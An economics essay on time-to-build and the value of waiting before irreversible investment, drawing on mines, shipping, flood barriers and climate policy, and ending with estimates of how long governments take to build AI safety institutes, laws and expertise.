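In *The Facts About Time*, Koeva Brooks (2000) used newspaper and trade-journal articles to track new plants built by listed firms. In most industries a plant took about two years to build. Larger plants generally took no longer, and the business cycle made no difference to construction time. Only 9 per cent of the firms delayed or abandoned their projects.

Two years is short compared with the lags of six years or more that the theory's most striking results need. But in a data set of Indian projects costing more than 10 million rupees, from steel plants to irrigation canals, a tenth of projects take more than ten years to build, though the median is 2.5 years and the average 3.5. The nuclear plants in Pindyck's study took about as long as these slowest projects.

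Estimates of time to build depend heavily on which stage they start from. Marmer and Slade (2018), in *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build*, cite a 1976 US Bureau of Mines circular in which copper mines took about two years on average to construct, but about six from the purchase of the deposit to first production. Venditti (2023), in *Copper Mines Are Taking Longer*, puts the average time to develop a new copper mine at over a decade. American commercial buildings spend about a year and a half in planning and about as long in construction. Oh, Yang and Yoon (2024), in *Land development and frictions to housing supply over the business cycle*, find that American residential developments take about three years, including work on the land, and that the time varies widely between places.

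When the measurement starts also matters for explaining delays. *Completion Time of Multifamily Projects Keeps Getting Longer* (2022), from the American home builders' association NAHB, reports that multifamily buildings finished in 2021 took an average of 17.5 months from authorization to completion. That time had been rising since 2013, while the time from start to completion had stayed the same in recent years. NAHB blames a more burdensome authorization process. But the measurement starts after the developer has the permit, so the extra time falls between the permit and the first work on site. Developers waiting for better news before starting work would produce the same figures.

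New ships take longer to arrive when demand for them is high. *Disentangling demand and supply shocks in the shipping freight market* gives a delivery time of 18 months or more, depending on the market and the shipyards' spare capacity. Baltic Exchange's *Baltic Investor Index Quarterly* (2023) put the average at more than three years, the longest since 2010, although some dry bulk ships were available in 30 months. In April 2025 the average for bulk carriers passed 2.5 years, a seven-year high, according to IFCHOR GALBRAITHS's *Average lead time for new bulk carrier orders have risen* (2025).

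The Baltic Exchange commentary argues that investors who expect costs and lead times to rise have some reason to order ships now. But IFCHOR GALBRAITHS, a ship broker, thinks long delivery times, along with high prices and an uncertain economy, are putting buyers off.

### Uncertainty usually delays investment

Most studies of whole economies, industries and individual firms find that investment falls when uncertainty rises, according to the survey in Marmer and Slade. In *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, Leahy and Whited (1996) ran simple tests on a panel of American manufacturers and found a negative effect, as theories of irreversible investment predict. They found no evidence that uncertainty raises investment through convexity, and the prediction that the effect reverses for slow projects also depends on convexity. The exceptions in the survey include spending on oil and gas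 and on R&D. Pindyck's model of learning by building would predict the exception for R&D.

Firm-level studies usually measure uncertainty by the volatility of a company's share price. This covers every risk the company faces, but share prices also move with fads and respond to the investment decisions that the study is trying to explain. Yearly capital spending combines repairs with new plants and quick projects with slow ones, so it cannot show whether slow projects behave differently.

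Studies of single projects are closer to the theory, because each observation is a decision to go ahead or wait. Marmer and Slade list six from other researchers, which use four different measures of uncertainty:

| Decision | Measure of uncertainty | Effect on investment |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling oil and gas wells, US | Price volatility implied by futures options | Negative |
| Expanding refineries | Volatility of forward refining margins | Negative |
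| Drilling oil and gas wells, UK | Errors of a random-walk price model | Negative, not significant |
| Closing and reopening gold mines | Volatility of past price changes | Negative, not significant |
| Developing oil fields | Errors of a random-walk price model | Mixed |
| Building condominiums | Volatility of past price changes | Negative for risks specific to the project |

The condominium study is *Irreversible investment, real options, and competition* (Bulan, Mayer and Somerville, 2009). Marmer and Slade suggest that new oil fields and condominiums fit the theory of lags better than wells do, which might explain why the results for fields and condominiums are more mixed. The comparison is only suggestive because the studies differ in method and in how they measure uncertainty.

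Harchaoui and Lasserre (1995), in *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment*, tested the mark-up that the theory prescribes. Their sample covered 60 large capacity investments that Canadian copper mines made between 1961 and 1980, plus up to six earlier years for each one in which the firm had held off investing, for 355 observations in all. For each date, they calculated the mark-up from interest rates, the copper price trend and the price's volatility, which they estimated from data going back to 1940. The average mark-up was between 1.43 and 2, depending on how they treated risk.

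The price at which firms invest should move one for one with the calculated mark-up if they follow the theory, and should not depend on it if they follow the NPV rule. Harchaoui and Lasserre rejected the NPV rule in all three versions of their test, and in two of them the response was statistically compatible with one for one. The published version, Harchaoui and Lasserre (2001), adds simulations in which the copper price returns to a normal level, and the results still hold.

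This is good evidence that investors demand more than the NPV rule requires, but weaker evidence about the effect of uncertainty. Estimated volatility ranged only from 11 to 16 per cent, while interest rates, which also enter the mark-up, varied proportionally more. The estimated effect of volatility is modest, since doubling it would raise the trigger price by about 16 per cent. The model also leaves out construction time, so it cannot be used to test whether lags matter.

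Firms that demand a mark-up can still invest at the wrong time. Auger and Guzmán (2010) used hindsight to judge 51 decisions to open copper mines that started producing between 1957 and 1999. With a 15 per cent discount rate, fewer than half came at the right time, which was when prices were low. Mistakes in timing and size lost 49 per cent of the value that the best choices would have produced. The developers could not have known those prices in advance, so the loss is better evidence of how hard copper prices are to predict than of whether firms follow a sensible rule.

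### Houses left half-built

Uncertainty can also delay a project after work has begun, at least if the builder can pause. Oh and Yoon (2020), in *Time to build and the real-options channel of residential investment*, estimated a model of the American housing boom and bust of 2002 to 2011 in which builders pay for a house in stages, cannot recover the money and sometimes run into bottlenecks. Bottlenecks caused most of the delays in the boom. Uncertainty, which rose by 21.6 per cent between 2002 and 2009, caused further delay in the bust, much of it from builders who put off finishing houses they had started but not yet sold.

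Construction slowed in both periods, so a long building time is not in itself a sign of uncertainty. Oh and Yoon separate the causes with a model that assumes builders act on the value of waiting, and the split is reliable only if that assumption holds. In their 2017 working paper, they cite falling house prices as well as uncertainty. Both occurred at the same time, which makes their effects hard to tell apart.

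Factories seem to behave differently from houses. In the sample Koeva Brooks collected, recessions did not lengthen construction, and few firms changed their plans. A half-built factory may be harder to leave idle than an unsold house, so Majd and Pindyck's model, in which firms can pause construction freely, probably fits factories less well.

Developers of commercial buildings often abandon projects, but they do so before construction. In American data on more than 200,000 projects, around 40 per cent of those in planning, by value, never reach construction. Planning thus works like the low-cost first stage in the models. Studies that look only at buildings under construction have a selection problem, because they miss the projects that bad news has already stopped.

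Another difficulty is that firms partly choose how long to take. *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025) uses project-level data from India to measure how building time responds to what firms do. If firms build faster when they expect to earn more, quick and slow projects also differ in how eager their owners were to invest. Slow projects may then respond weakly to uncertainty because their owners were never in a hurry, rather than because the lag changed the value of waiting.

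### Copper mines that opened sooner

Two studies of shipping examine what would happen if ships took no time to build. Kalouptsidi (2014), in *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping*, used secondhand ship prices to estimate a model of how shipowners enter and leave the market. Removing the building time in that model lowers ship prices and makes investment higher and more volatile. *Optimal investment timing in the dry bulk shipping sector* (2015) used data from 2000 to 2013 on Capesize ships, the largest class of dry bulk carrier, and found that removing the delay lowers the trigger for investment.

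Neither result contradicts the claim that a lag alone leaves the mark-up unchanged, because removing the lag also lowers the break-even value. Learning about the value of waiting requires studying how investors respond to uncertainty.

Marmer and Slade study 340 American copper mines that opened between 1835 and 1986. They assume that each developer committed to the mine two years before it opened, and they measure uncertainty by the volatility of the real copper price over the previous three years. They compare the year of the commitment with the three years before it.

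Developers tended to commit when the copper price had been more volatile. Since each mine contributes one year of commitment and three of waiting, the average chance of commitment in any year of the sample is 25 per cent. A one-standard-deviation rise in volatility increases that chance to about 29 per cent, and this increase is roughly two-thirds as large as the one from a similar rise in the copper price. The same rise in volatility lowers the estimated trigger price by 11 to 13 per cent of the average real price. The direction of the effect did not change when Marmer and Slade allowed for wars, cartels, price controls, new technology or the recent trend in prices.

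Three yearly price changes are a rough guide to what investors expected, but random errors of this kind usually hide an effect rather than create one. A bigger limitation is that every mine in the sample eventually opened, so the result is about when mines opened, not how many. Marmer and Slade point this out and report that Slade, in *The Rise and Fall of an Industry* (2014), used more aggregate data on openings in the same industry and period and found that higher uncertainty reduces the number of copper mines opened each year.

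Marmer and Slade also cannot show from the sample alone that the lag is responsible, because they assume the same building time for every mine. They connect the lag to the result by fitting the corrected form of Bar-Ilan and Strange's entry and exit model to the data. At their estimated average costs, the trigger price first rises with volatility and then falls, and about 58 per cent of the observations are in the range where it falls.

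This fit depends on an implausible estimate. In the fitted model, an owner who closes a mine recovers 97 per cent of its construction cost on average, and never less than 80 per cent. Marmer and Slade call this puzzling. They suggest that true volatility may have been higher than they measured, or that developers could scale back a mine during construction, but they have no data to distinguish between these explanations.

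Spending that the owner can almost entirely recover is hardly irreversible, so there is little value in waiting to begin with. Without the resale value, the model's prediction changes. Suppose a mine has the average costs from the fitted model, a two-year lag, a 5 per cent discount rate and no risk of running out of ore. Even if its owner could stop and restart production freely, the best trigger would rise with volatility:

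| Volatility σ | Trigger price, as a multiple of operating cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 |
| 0.10 | about 1.4 |
| 0.20 | about 1.6 |

With a two-year lag and no resale, the theory predicts that uncertainty would delay these mines. The developers may have responded to volatility for a reason that has little to do with building time.

The evidence for a reversal is therefore weak. The direct test covers one industry with a short lag, and although it finds the predicted sign, the theory does not explain the reasons well. The milder prediction, that a long lag makes investors less sensitive to uncertainty, is compatible with the mixed results for oil fields and condominiums. A proper test would compare quick and slow projects that face the same volatility, which none of these studies does.

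## Warning time against building time

A flood barrier pays for itself only if a flood comes, which may never happen. The electric utility had a similar problem, because a shortage could cost it far more than idle capacity. But its demand grew every year, so a plant ordered too early would eventually be used, while protection against a hazard that turns out not to exist never is. Planners can avoid that waste by waiting for a warning, but the warning may leave too little time to build the protection.

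### Quasi-option value

Environmental economists discovered the value of waiting by studying whether to develop wilderness. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered land that a society could leave wild or develop. Development is irreversible, and people learn more about its consequences over time. A planner who accounts for that future learning has a stronger reason to leave the land alone for now, even if he is indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher called this extra value of waiting quasi-option value, and the French economist Claude Henry made much the same argument that year. An OECD manual on cost-benefit analysis describes it as what a planner gains in information by putting off an irreversible commitment.

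Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that the argument assumes independent learning, meaning that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. The argument therefore does not cover facts that only development can reveal.

Quasi-option value differs from the value of waiting in the investment models, as Pindyck's example of an $800 widget factory shows. Building now is worth $300, waiting a year to see the price before deciding is worth $386, and committing now to build next year regardless of price is worth $273. Quasi-option value is the difference between the two plans that wait, about $114. The financial value of waiting is the difference between waiting to decide and building now, $86. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) doubles every price and cost in the example and gets $227 and $173.

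The $114 is the expected loss that waiting avoids ($125 in Bernanke's rule), discounted by a year. The remaining $27 is the $30 net cost of the delay, also discounted by a year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, asked how the two values were related and later argued that they were equivalent. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* found flaws in his proof and split the financial value into the quasi-option value and a pure postponement value, which for the factory is the $27 loss.

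A positive quasi-option value therefore does not mean that waiting is worthwhile. If the factory cost $600, the quasi-option value would still be $23, but the firm should build at once because the delay would cost more than $23.

### Irreversible on both sides

For Arrow and Fisher, waiting and protecting were the same, since both meant leaving the land alone. They differ when protection costs money. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) describes two irreversibilities with opposite effects on when to act. A utility that fits scrubbers to its chimneys cannot get the money back, which is a reason to wait for better information. But pollution that stays in the air or kills a forest is also irreversible, and preventing it brings what he calls a sunk benefit, which is a reason to act now.

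In his example, 300,000 tons of a pollutant are emitted each year, and 2 per cent of the stock breaks down naturally. Each ton does $20 of damage a year, a figure with no trend and a volatility of 0.20. Stopping the emissions permanently costs $2 billion. At 4 per cent interest, the damage avoided is worth $2.5 billion, so acting now yields a net $0.5 billion. The right to act later is worth more, $0.78 billion, so society should wait until the damage reaches $32 a ton, twice the $16 at which the benefits first cover the cost.

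If the pollutant never broke down, the damage would be harder to reverse and the trigger would fall from $32 to $21. But the break-even level would also fall, from $16 to $11, so the mark-up would still be 2. In this model, lasting damage makes acting more worthwhile but does not reduce the relative value of the right to wait. A lag between adopting the policy and cutting the emissions would also leave the mark-up at 2, as it did for a builder who could not stop.

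Pindyck reports that Kolstad found a similar tension in a three-period model. If policy has no sunk cost, faster learning means society should pollute less at the start. If the cost is partly sunk, uncertainty can raise or lower early emissions.

In Pindyck's model, damage builds up gradually, so a year's delay adds only the damage from that year's pollution. Many other hazards strike on a single date that nobody knows, and protection finished a month after that date is useless. There may be a warning first, such as a tremor, a near miss or, with AI systems, an incident that does little harm itself.

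### Start now, or at the warning?

A simple rule captures the choice. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

A hazard is real with probability p. If it is real, a warning will come at some point, and the harm will follow after a warning time of D years. Protection costs C, takes T years to build, and averts a loss of A if it is ready before the harm. Planners can start now, or wait and build only if the warning comes.

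Waiting saves the cost whenever the hazard is not real, which is worth (1 − p)C on average. It also loses some protection. An immediate start is in time if the harm comes more than T years from now, whereas a start at the warning is in time only if D is longer than T. Planners should therefore start now if

pA · [P(harm comes after T) − P(D > T)] > (1 − p)C.

The square brackets contain the probability that an immediate start would be in time and a start at the warning would be too late.

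Suppose that p is 0.1, A is 100 and C is 2. If the hazard is real, the warning is equally likely at every moment and takes five years to come on average, and the harm then follows after two years on average, again equally likely at every moment. The probability in brackets is (5/3)·(e^(−T/5) − e^(−T/2)), and it has to exceed 0.18. The table gives the expected loss averted less the expected cost under each plan:

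| Years to build | Chance that the harm comes later | Chance that the warning leaves enough time | Start now | Wait for the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 88% | 7.97 | 8.62 |
| 1 | 96% | 61% | 7.60 | 5.87 |
| 3 | 77% | 22% | 5.66 | 2.03 |
| 6 | 47% | 5% | 2.69 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 22% | 0.7% | 0.21 | −0.13 |
| 15 | 8% | 0.1% | −1.17 | −0.19 |

Starting now is better than waiting if building takes between about 0.4 and 11 years, and its advantage peaks at 3.6 when building takes about three years. If building takes less than about 0.4 years, planners who wait can nearly always finish after the warning, so they get almost full protection and avoid paying to protect against hazards that aren't real. If it takes more than about 11 years, the harm will probably come before the work is done even if they start today.

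If building takes more than 7.8 years, a project started at the warning averts less loss than it costs, so planners who have waited should ignore the warning. The choice is then between starting now and never building. Starting now is better for building times up to about 10.5 years. Beyond that, the project fails the ordinary NPV rule because it will probably be finished too late, so never building is better.

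The mark-up shows the value of waiting more clearly. Here it is the smallest loss A that justifies starting now, divided by the smallest loss that justifies it under the NPV rule. When building takes three months, those losses are 157 and 20, for a mark-up of 7.8. The mark-up falls to 2.4 when building takes one year and 1.3 when it takes three, and it is practically 1 from about six years on.

A planner who waits for a warning loses everything if the warning leaves too little time to build, and nothing otherwise. A longer building time makes it more likely that the warning will come too late, so a lag on its own reduces the value of waiting here, although it did not for the builder who had to finish.

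The result depends on warning time being short compared with building time. If every warning came exactly ten years ahead, waiting for it would not reduce protection from any project that took less than ten years to build.

### Warnings that fail

False alarms make waiting less attractive, because planners who act on them pay for protection they don't need. If half of the harmless hazards set off an alarm, waiting saves half as much, and starting now is better for any protection that takes longer than about 0.2 years to build.

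Missed warnings do more to weaken the case for waiting. Some harms come without warning, and people may fail to recognise a warning or argue about it until it is too late. In the example, if more than about 18 per cent of real hazards gave no recognised warning, planners should start building now even if they could build instantly.

Discounting favours waiting, because starting now brings the spending forward, while the harm it averts may be many years away. At 5 per cent interest, the advantage of starting a three-year project now falls from 3.6 to 1.9, and starting now is best only for projects that take between about 0.6 and 7.4 years.

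The longer planners go without a warning, the less likely it also becomes that the hazard is real. After five years without one, the probability falls from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent, and after five and a half years a three-year project is no longer worth starting ahead of a warning. Planners who decide not to start today will therefore have even less reason to start next year, unless a warning comes. That would not be true of a hazard that grows with time, such as a rising sea.

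Planners can also do part of the work in advance. Suppose the first two years of the three-year project go to design, permits and land purchase, which take a fifth of the total cost, and construction in the last year can wait for the warning. Doing only the preparation now is better than building everything now or doing nothing yet if the chance that the hazard is real is roughly 1 to 6 per cent. The preparation costs little if the hazard never appears, and it cuts the time needed after a warning from three years to one. The *TE2100 Plan* for London's flood defences, discussed below, works in a similar way.

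### Emission cuts under an unknown ceiling

Cutting carbon emissions is slow for much the same reasons as construction, though it has no single completion date. Cars, power stations and refineries last from ten to 40 years, and buildings and roads last longer. Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, asked how this inertia should affect the timing of cuts when nobody knows how deep they will have to be.

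Ha-Duong and colleagues' model finds the cheapest path of emissions that keeps the concentration of carbon dioxide below a ceiling. The cost depends on how deep the cuts are and how fast they deepen. An inertia parameter, measured in years, determines how much speed adds to the cost. They thought that earlier climate models implied a value of about 20 years and that the evidence pointed to 40 to 60, partly because new energy sources had taken about 50 years to go from 1 per cent to half of their potential. They ran the model with values of 20 and 50 years.

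In the uncertain case, the ceiling is equally likely to be 450, 550 or 650 parts per million (ppm), and planners learn which in 2020. The table gives the best cut in that year, compared with emissions under no policy, and the extra cost of starting in 2020 instead of 1997 if the ceiling is known to be 450:

| Inertia and discount rate | Best cut, ceiling known to be 550 | Best cut, ceiling uncertain | Extra cost of a late start, ceiling 450 |
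|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years, 3% | 7% | 14% | 70% |
| 50 years, 5% | 4% | 11% | 72% |
| 20 years, 3% | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| 20 years, 5% | 3% | 9% | 32% |

Uncertainty about the ceiling at least doubles the best early cut, even when the average stays at 550, because cutting too much too soon costs less than starting too late. Planners who start late and then learn that the ceiling is 450 have to squeeze the whole transition into a few decades. With 50 years of inertia and a 3 per cent discount rate, a late start adds 70 per cent to the cost if the ceiling is 450 but only 4 per cent if it is 650.

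The best cut in 2020 also depends on when planners learn the ceiling. With no cuts, the concentration would pass 450 ppm around 2030, so learning the ceiling in 2020 gives about ten years' warning in a system that takes decades to change. If planners learned it in 2035 instead, the best cut in 2020 would rise from 14 to 21 per cent, close to the 24 per cent that would be best if they knew from the start that the ceiling was 450 ppm.

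Ha-Duong and colleagues stress the role of inertia, but their results only partly support this. Inertia greatly raises the cost of a late start, but uncertainty adds six or seven percentage points to the best early cut whether inertia is 20 years or 50. The length of inertia does change this effect under their alternative cost formula, which adds a cost for speed only when cuts outpace the normal replacement of equipment. Uncertainty then adds four or five points if inertia is 20 years and ten or eleven if it is 50.

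Planners in this model can always speed up the work by spending more, whereas planners in the warning rule need T years whatever they spend. A late start in the model is therefore expensive but seldom disastrous, so the model probably understates the case for acting early when money can't shorten the work.

The calculation was a response to a 1996 study by Wigley, Richels and Edmonds, which found that putting off most of the cuts was cheaper if the target was known. Many readers took this as a reason to do nothing. Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha Duong (1998) replied that action is different from abatement, because inertia may mean that society has to act now to be able to cut more later. For example, Ha-Duong and colleagues recommend paying attention to the carbon content of new and replacement equipment, which costs less than scrapping equipment early.

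### Decision dates on the Thames

London decided to build its flood barrier only after a warning, the North Sea flood of 1953. According to The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, planners settled on a location in the late 1960s, work began in 1974 and the barrier opened in 1984. That was 31 years after the flood, ten of which were spent on construction.

Bridgwater in Somerset is now going through something similar. According to The Construction Index's *Stemming the rising tide* (2026), planners conceived a tidal barrier there in early 2014, after severe floods nearby. Enabling work began in early 2023. In *Bridgwater Tidal Barrier Scheme gets a more efficient design* (2026), the Environment Agency, which manages England's main flood defences, expected another five or six years of work. The project would then finish 17 or 18 years after the floods, with about nine of those years spent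 before work started on site.

The barrier should protect the town against a tidal flood with a one in 200 chance of happening in any year. The chance of at least one such flood in 18 years is about 9 per cent, so the town will probably avoid one in that time. For a rare hazard, the first disaster may leave enough time to prepare for the second, though that does not help the people hit by the first.

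One main purpose of the Environment Agency's *TE2100 Plan* (2012) was to avoid this pattern in London by planning ahead instead of waiting for the next flood to force society to act. The plan covers the tidal Thames to the end of the century and tracks indicators of change so that planners can revise its dates as the evidence changes. The agency expected the existing defences to need major changes by 2070. After looking at lead times, it brought forward the start of planning, design and construction for a new or upgraded barrier to 2050.

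At 3 per cent interest, each year's delay in building a new £20 billion barrier saves £600 million, and later planners will know more about how fast the sea is rising. Because sea level changes slowly, they should have decades of warning, and waiting costs little when the warning is that long.

The first full review changed several of the dates, as set out in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had told ministers of a still earlier need. The dates have moved as follows:

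| | 2012 plan | 2023 update | Officials, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on the barrier's successor | 2050 | 2040 | Perhaps at once |
| Successor in use | 2070 | 2070 | 2050 to 2060 |
| Raise the defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 | No new date reported |

In 2023 the Environment Agency brought the decision on replacing the barrier forward by ten years to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the sea was rising at the rate the original plan had expected, so there was still no reason to replace the barrier before 2070. For the defences downstream of the barrier, the Agency raised its estimate of planning time from five years to between 10 and 15 but kept the deadline at 2040, so planning has to begin five to ten years sooner.

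The upstream deadline moved for a different reason. The Environment Agency says that closing the barrier too often makes it less reliable, because crews cannot maintain it properly. Higher walls upstream would let it stay open for more tides.

The 2026 revision came from the same source of wear. The officials said the gates were closing more often than planners had expected, and the Financial Times reported that closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. The officials put the cost of a replacement at £20 billion or more. Rosanes notes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that earlier public estimates were £6 billion to £9 billion. The Environment Agency has not adopted the new dates in its published plan and has said publicly only that it is assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

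If construction takes 30 years, as officials say it could, London must start by 2030 to have a new barrier by 2060, and had to start by 2020 to have one by 2050. The current plan is to decide in 2040, which would deliver the barrier in 2070 at the earliest, 10 to 20 years late. The plan set its decision date exactly one construction period before the expected need, which left no margin in case London needed the barrier sooner.

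## How long AI safety capacity takes to build

AI safety capacity means the institutions, trained people, tools and legal powers needed to find and limit dangerous behaviour or misuse of AI systems. Governments have built nearly all of theirs since 2020, so people who plan it have a much shorter record to go on than London's planners, who could judge how long a new barrier might take from the ten years it took to build the old one.

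Recorded lead times can be longer than the shortest possible time to build, because they include months when money was short or nobody was in a hurry. They can also be shorter than the time needed to build full capacity, because an institute may publish its first set of tests long before it can test everything it should. Each figure below therefore depends on which events mark the start and end of the period.

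### From one researcher to a hundred

When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the British government's new AI taskforce in June 2023, the department responsible had one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

By 5 February 2024, almost eight months after it started, the AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before their release (Hogarth 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). It published its first results on 20 May 2024, about eleven months after the start.

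Those first results were modest. The AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* covers five language models that were already in public use. According to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024), the institute released only partial results and identified the models by colour instead of name. By the end of its first year, the institute had evaluated 16 models and could run several tests at once.

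The institute says its test suites took thousands of hours to build. A team of 30 works about 1,200 hours a week, so even 10,000 hours would take it only about two months. Test-writing can't be divided up that neatly, but the estimate suggests hiring the team took more of the eleven months than writing the tests did. The institute also bought in help, and Hogarth reported more than 20 partner organisations in February 2024, twice as many as in his previous report.

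Access to the models came quickly. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models, and the institute was testing some of those models three months later.

The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024. By June 2026 it listed more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. The two counts may not cover the same jobs, but they imply that it added about three people a month on average. At that rate, it would take about three more years to double its technical staff.

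The British government wants the institute to grow faster. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported an additional £120 million for it in October 2026. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists several new bodies in the same budget, including a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. If the unit takes as long as the institute did, it will start work around the middle of 2027. It could start sooner, because Britain now has experienced evaluators, but any it recruits from the institute will leave fewer there.

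### Access and decline in the United States

The US government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the standards agency NIST. About ten months later, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, according to ANSI's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

The first joint test with the British institute followed soon afterwards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives the model's release date as 22 October 2024, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published the full report on the pre-release test four weeks later, on 19 November. The American effort therefore took a year, most of it spent obtaining access.

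In the investment models, a power plant lasts forever once it is built, but an institute can shrink. The American one is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (November 2026) described staff departures, a $10 million annual budget and a series of directors with short tenures. One lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

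The centre's careers page, which NIST (2026) updated on 30 September, also showed that neither the team that assesses frontier models nor the one that manages partnerships was hiring. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that in October the government was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

Sources told Transformer in the summer of 2026 that the centre was still testing frontier models, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its industry partner Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks in October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But outsiders can no longer read the centre's own findings, so by the measure used to date the end of the build in 2024, the United States has less capacity than it had then.

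Even a large, well-funded team can also be left with nothing to test if a foreign government or a company decides to withhold access to models. Britain's agreements with developers are voluntary, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In September 2026 Anthropic told the institute that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. By October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

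### Laws that take longer than the institutes

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. The Commission's AI Office, which opened that year, could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, until August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal. The original proposal did not include these rules, which lawmakers added during the negotiations.

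The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, will take longer still. They were due in August 2026, but the EU has moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. December 2027 is 79 months after the proposal. Lawmakers spent about 39 of those months agreeing on the law, gave companies 24 to prepare, and later added 16 more.

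The postponement was partly due to another delay, in writing technical standards. Companies were supposed to show that they complied with the Act by following these standards, but the European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline. The duties could have applied without the standards, but companies would have had to work out what the law required. The standards bodies had also begun before the Act was final, so they were writing detailed guidance for a text that was still changing.

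American states have moved faster than the European Union. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed it that December, and it takes effect in January 2027, about a year and a half after it passed. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, but its audits don't start until 2028. New York's law covers only the developers of the largest models, so there are fewer people to consult and fewer companies to prepare than under the European Act, which covers many uses of AI across 27 countries.

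An existing legal power can be used much faster than either. Transformer reported that the US Commerce Department made the formal decision to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and that CAISSI seems to have tested a model only days before it went offline. The test apparently had little influence on the decision, which followed lobbying by people close to the president. The government had the legal power and the evaluators but lacked a settled way to get test results to the person deciding.

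International agreements are at an even earlier stage. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That is a year after he announced the goal, and signing the compact would not by itself give anyone a way to check that countries comply.

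### Security and verification

Lead times for two kinds of AI safety capacity can only be forecast, because no one has finished building either. The first is security strong enough to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. The second is a technical means of checking that countries are keeping an AI agreement, for example by detecting large training runs they have not declared. Each forecast depends on how good the security or the checking has to be.

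Some of this work is ordinary construction. A secure data centre needs a site, power, guards and vetted staff, and each takes time even when the design is settled. Other parts still have to be invented. A country will not let foreign inspectors read its companies' code, so inspectors need a method that reveals enough about a training run to catch cheating without giving away trade secrets. Developing one resembles the first phase of Pindyck's project of unknown cost, where the builder learns how much work remains only by doing some of it.

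Burnham's principles for the compact include independent verification of how companies develop AI, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* in The Straits Times. If verification of the most sensitive work takes more than a year to develop, countries will have to either sign before they can check one another or leave that work out of the compact.

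### People take the longest

The British institute grew quickly because it hired people who had trained elsewhere. It measured its progress mainly by its team's combined years of experience with frontier AI, which reached 168 in January 2024. If all those years belonged to the 23 technical researchers, they averaged more than seven each. Geoffrey Irving, who joined as research director, had spent eight years in machine learning at Google Brain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

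The eight months Britain took to start testing therefore leave out most of the time it took to train the testers. The British record is a poor guide to how long this would take if many countries acted at once. The first institute to offer good jobs can fill its posts in months, but a dozen hiring together will compete for the same few people, both with each other and with companies that pay more.

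Some of that expertise takes a decade to acquire. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* sorts cyber tasks by the experience a person typically needs, from less than a year for apprentice-level tasks to more than ten years for expert-level tasks. AI models could complete apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and started to complete some expert-level tasks in 2025. They covered that range in about two years, compared with about ten for a person, although completing some expert tasks does not make a model an expert.

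Shorter training can bring in people who already have most of the skills. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* quotes Wallich, whose course on frontier AI has reached more than 400 civil servants. He now runs the Astra Fellowship, which helps AI safety organisations find and train researchers. A course can teach officials what test results mean, but it won't teach them to design the tests.

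Grants can also bring in researchers who already work in universities and companies. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced grants for 60 projects on AI alignment, the problem of making systems behave as their developers intend. The fund then totalled £27 million, or at most £450,000 per project on average. That can support a few people for a year or two, which is enough to move researchers into the field but not to train many new ones. Wallich told GovInsider that the number of safety staff at public institutions is not growing as fast as AI research in the private sector.

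### Capacity assembled in weeks

A company that already employs the right people can move much faster. In August 2026 Anthropic transferred about 150 engineers to safety and security work. The British institute had taken three years to recruit a technical staff of roughly that size.

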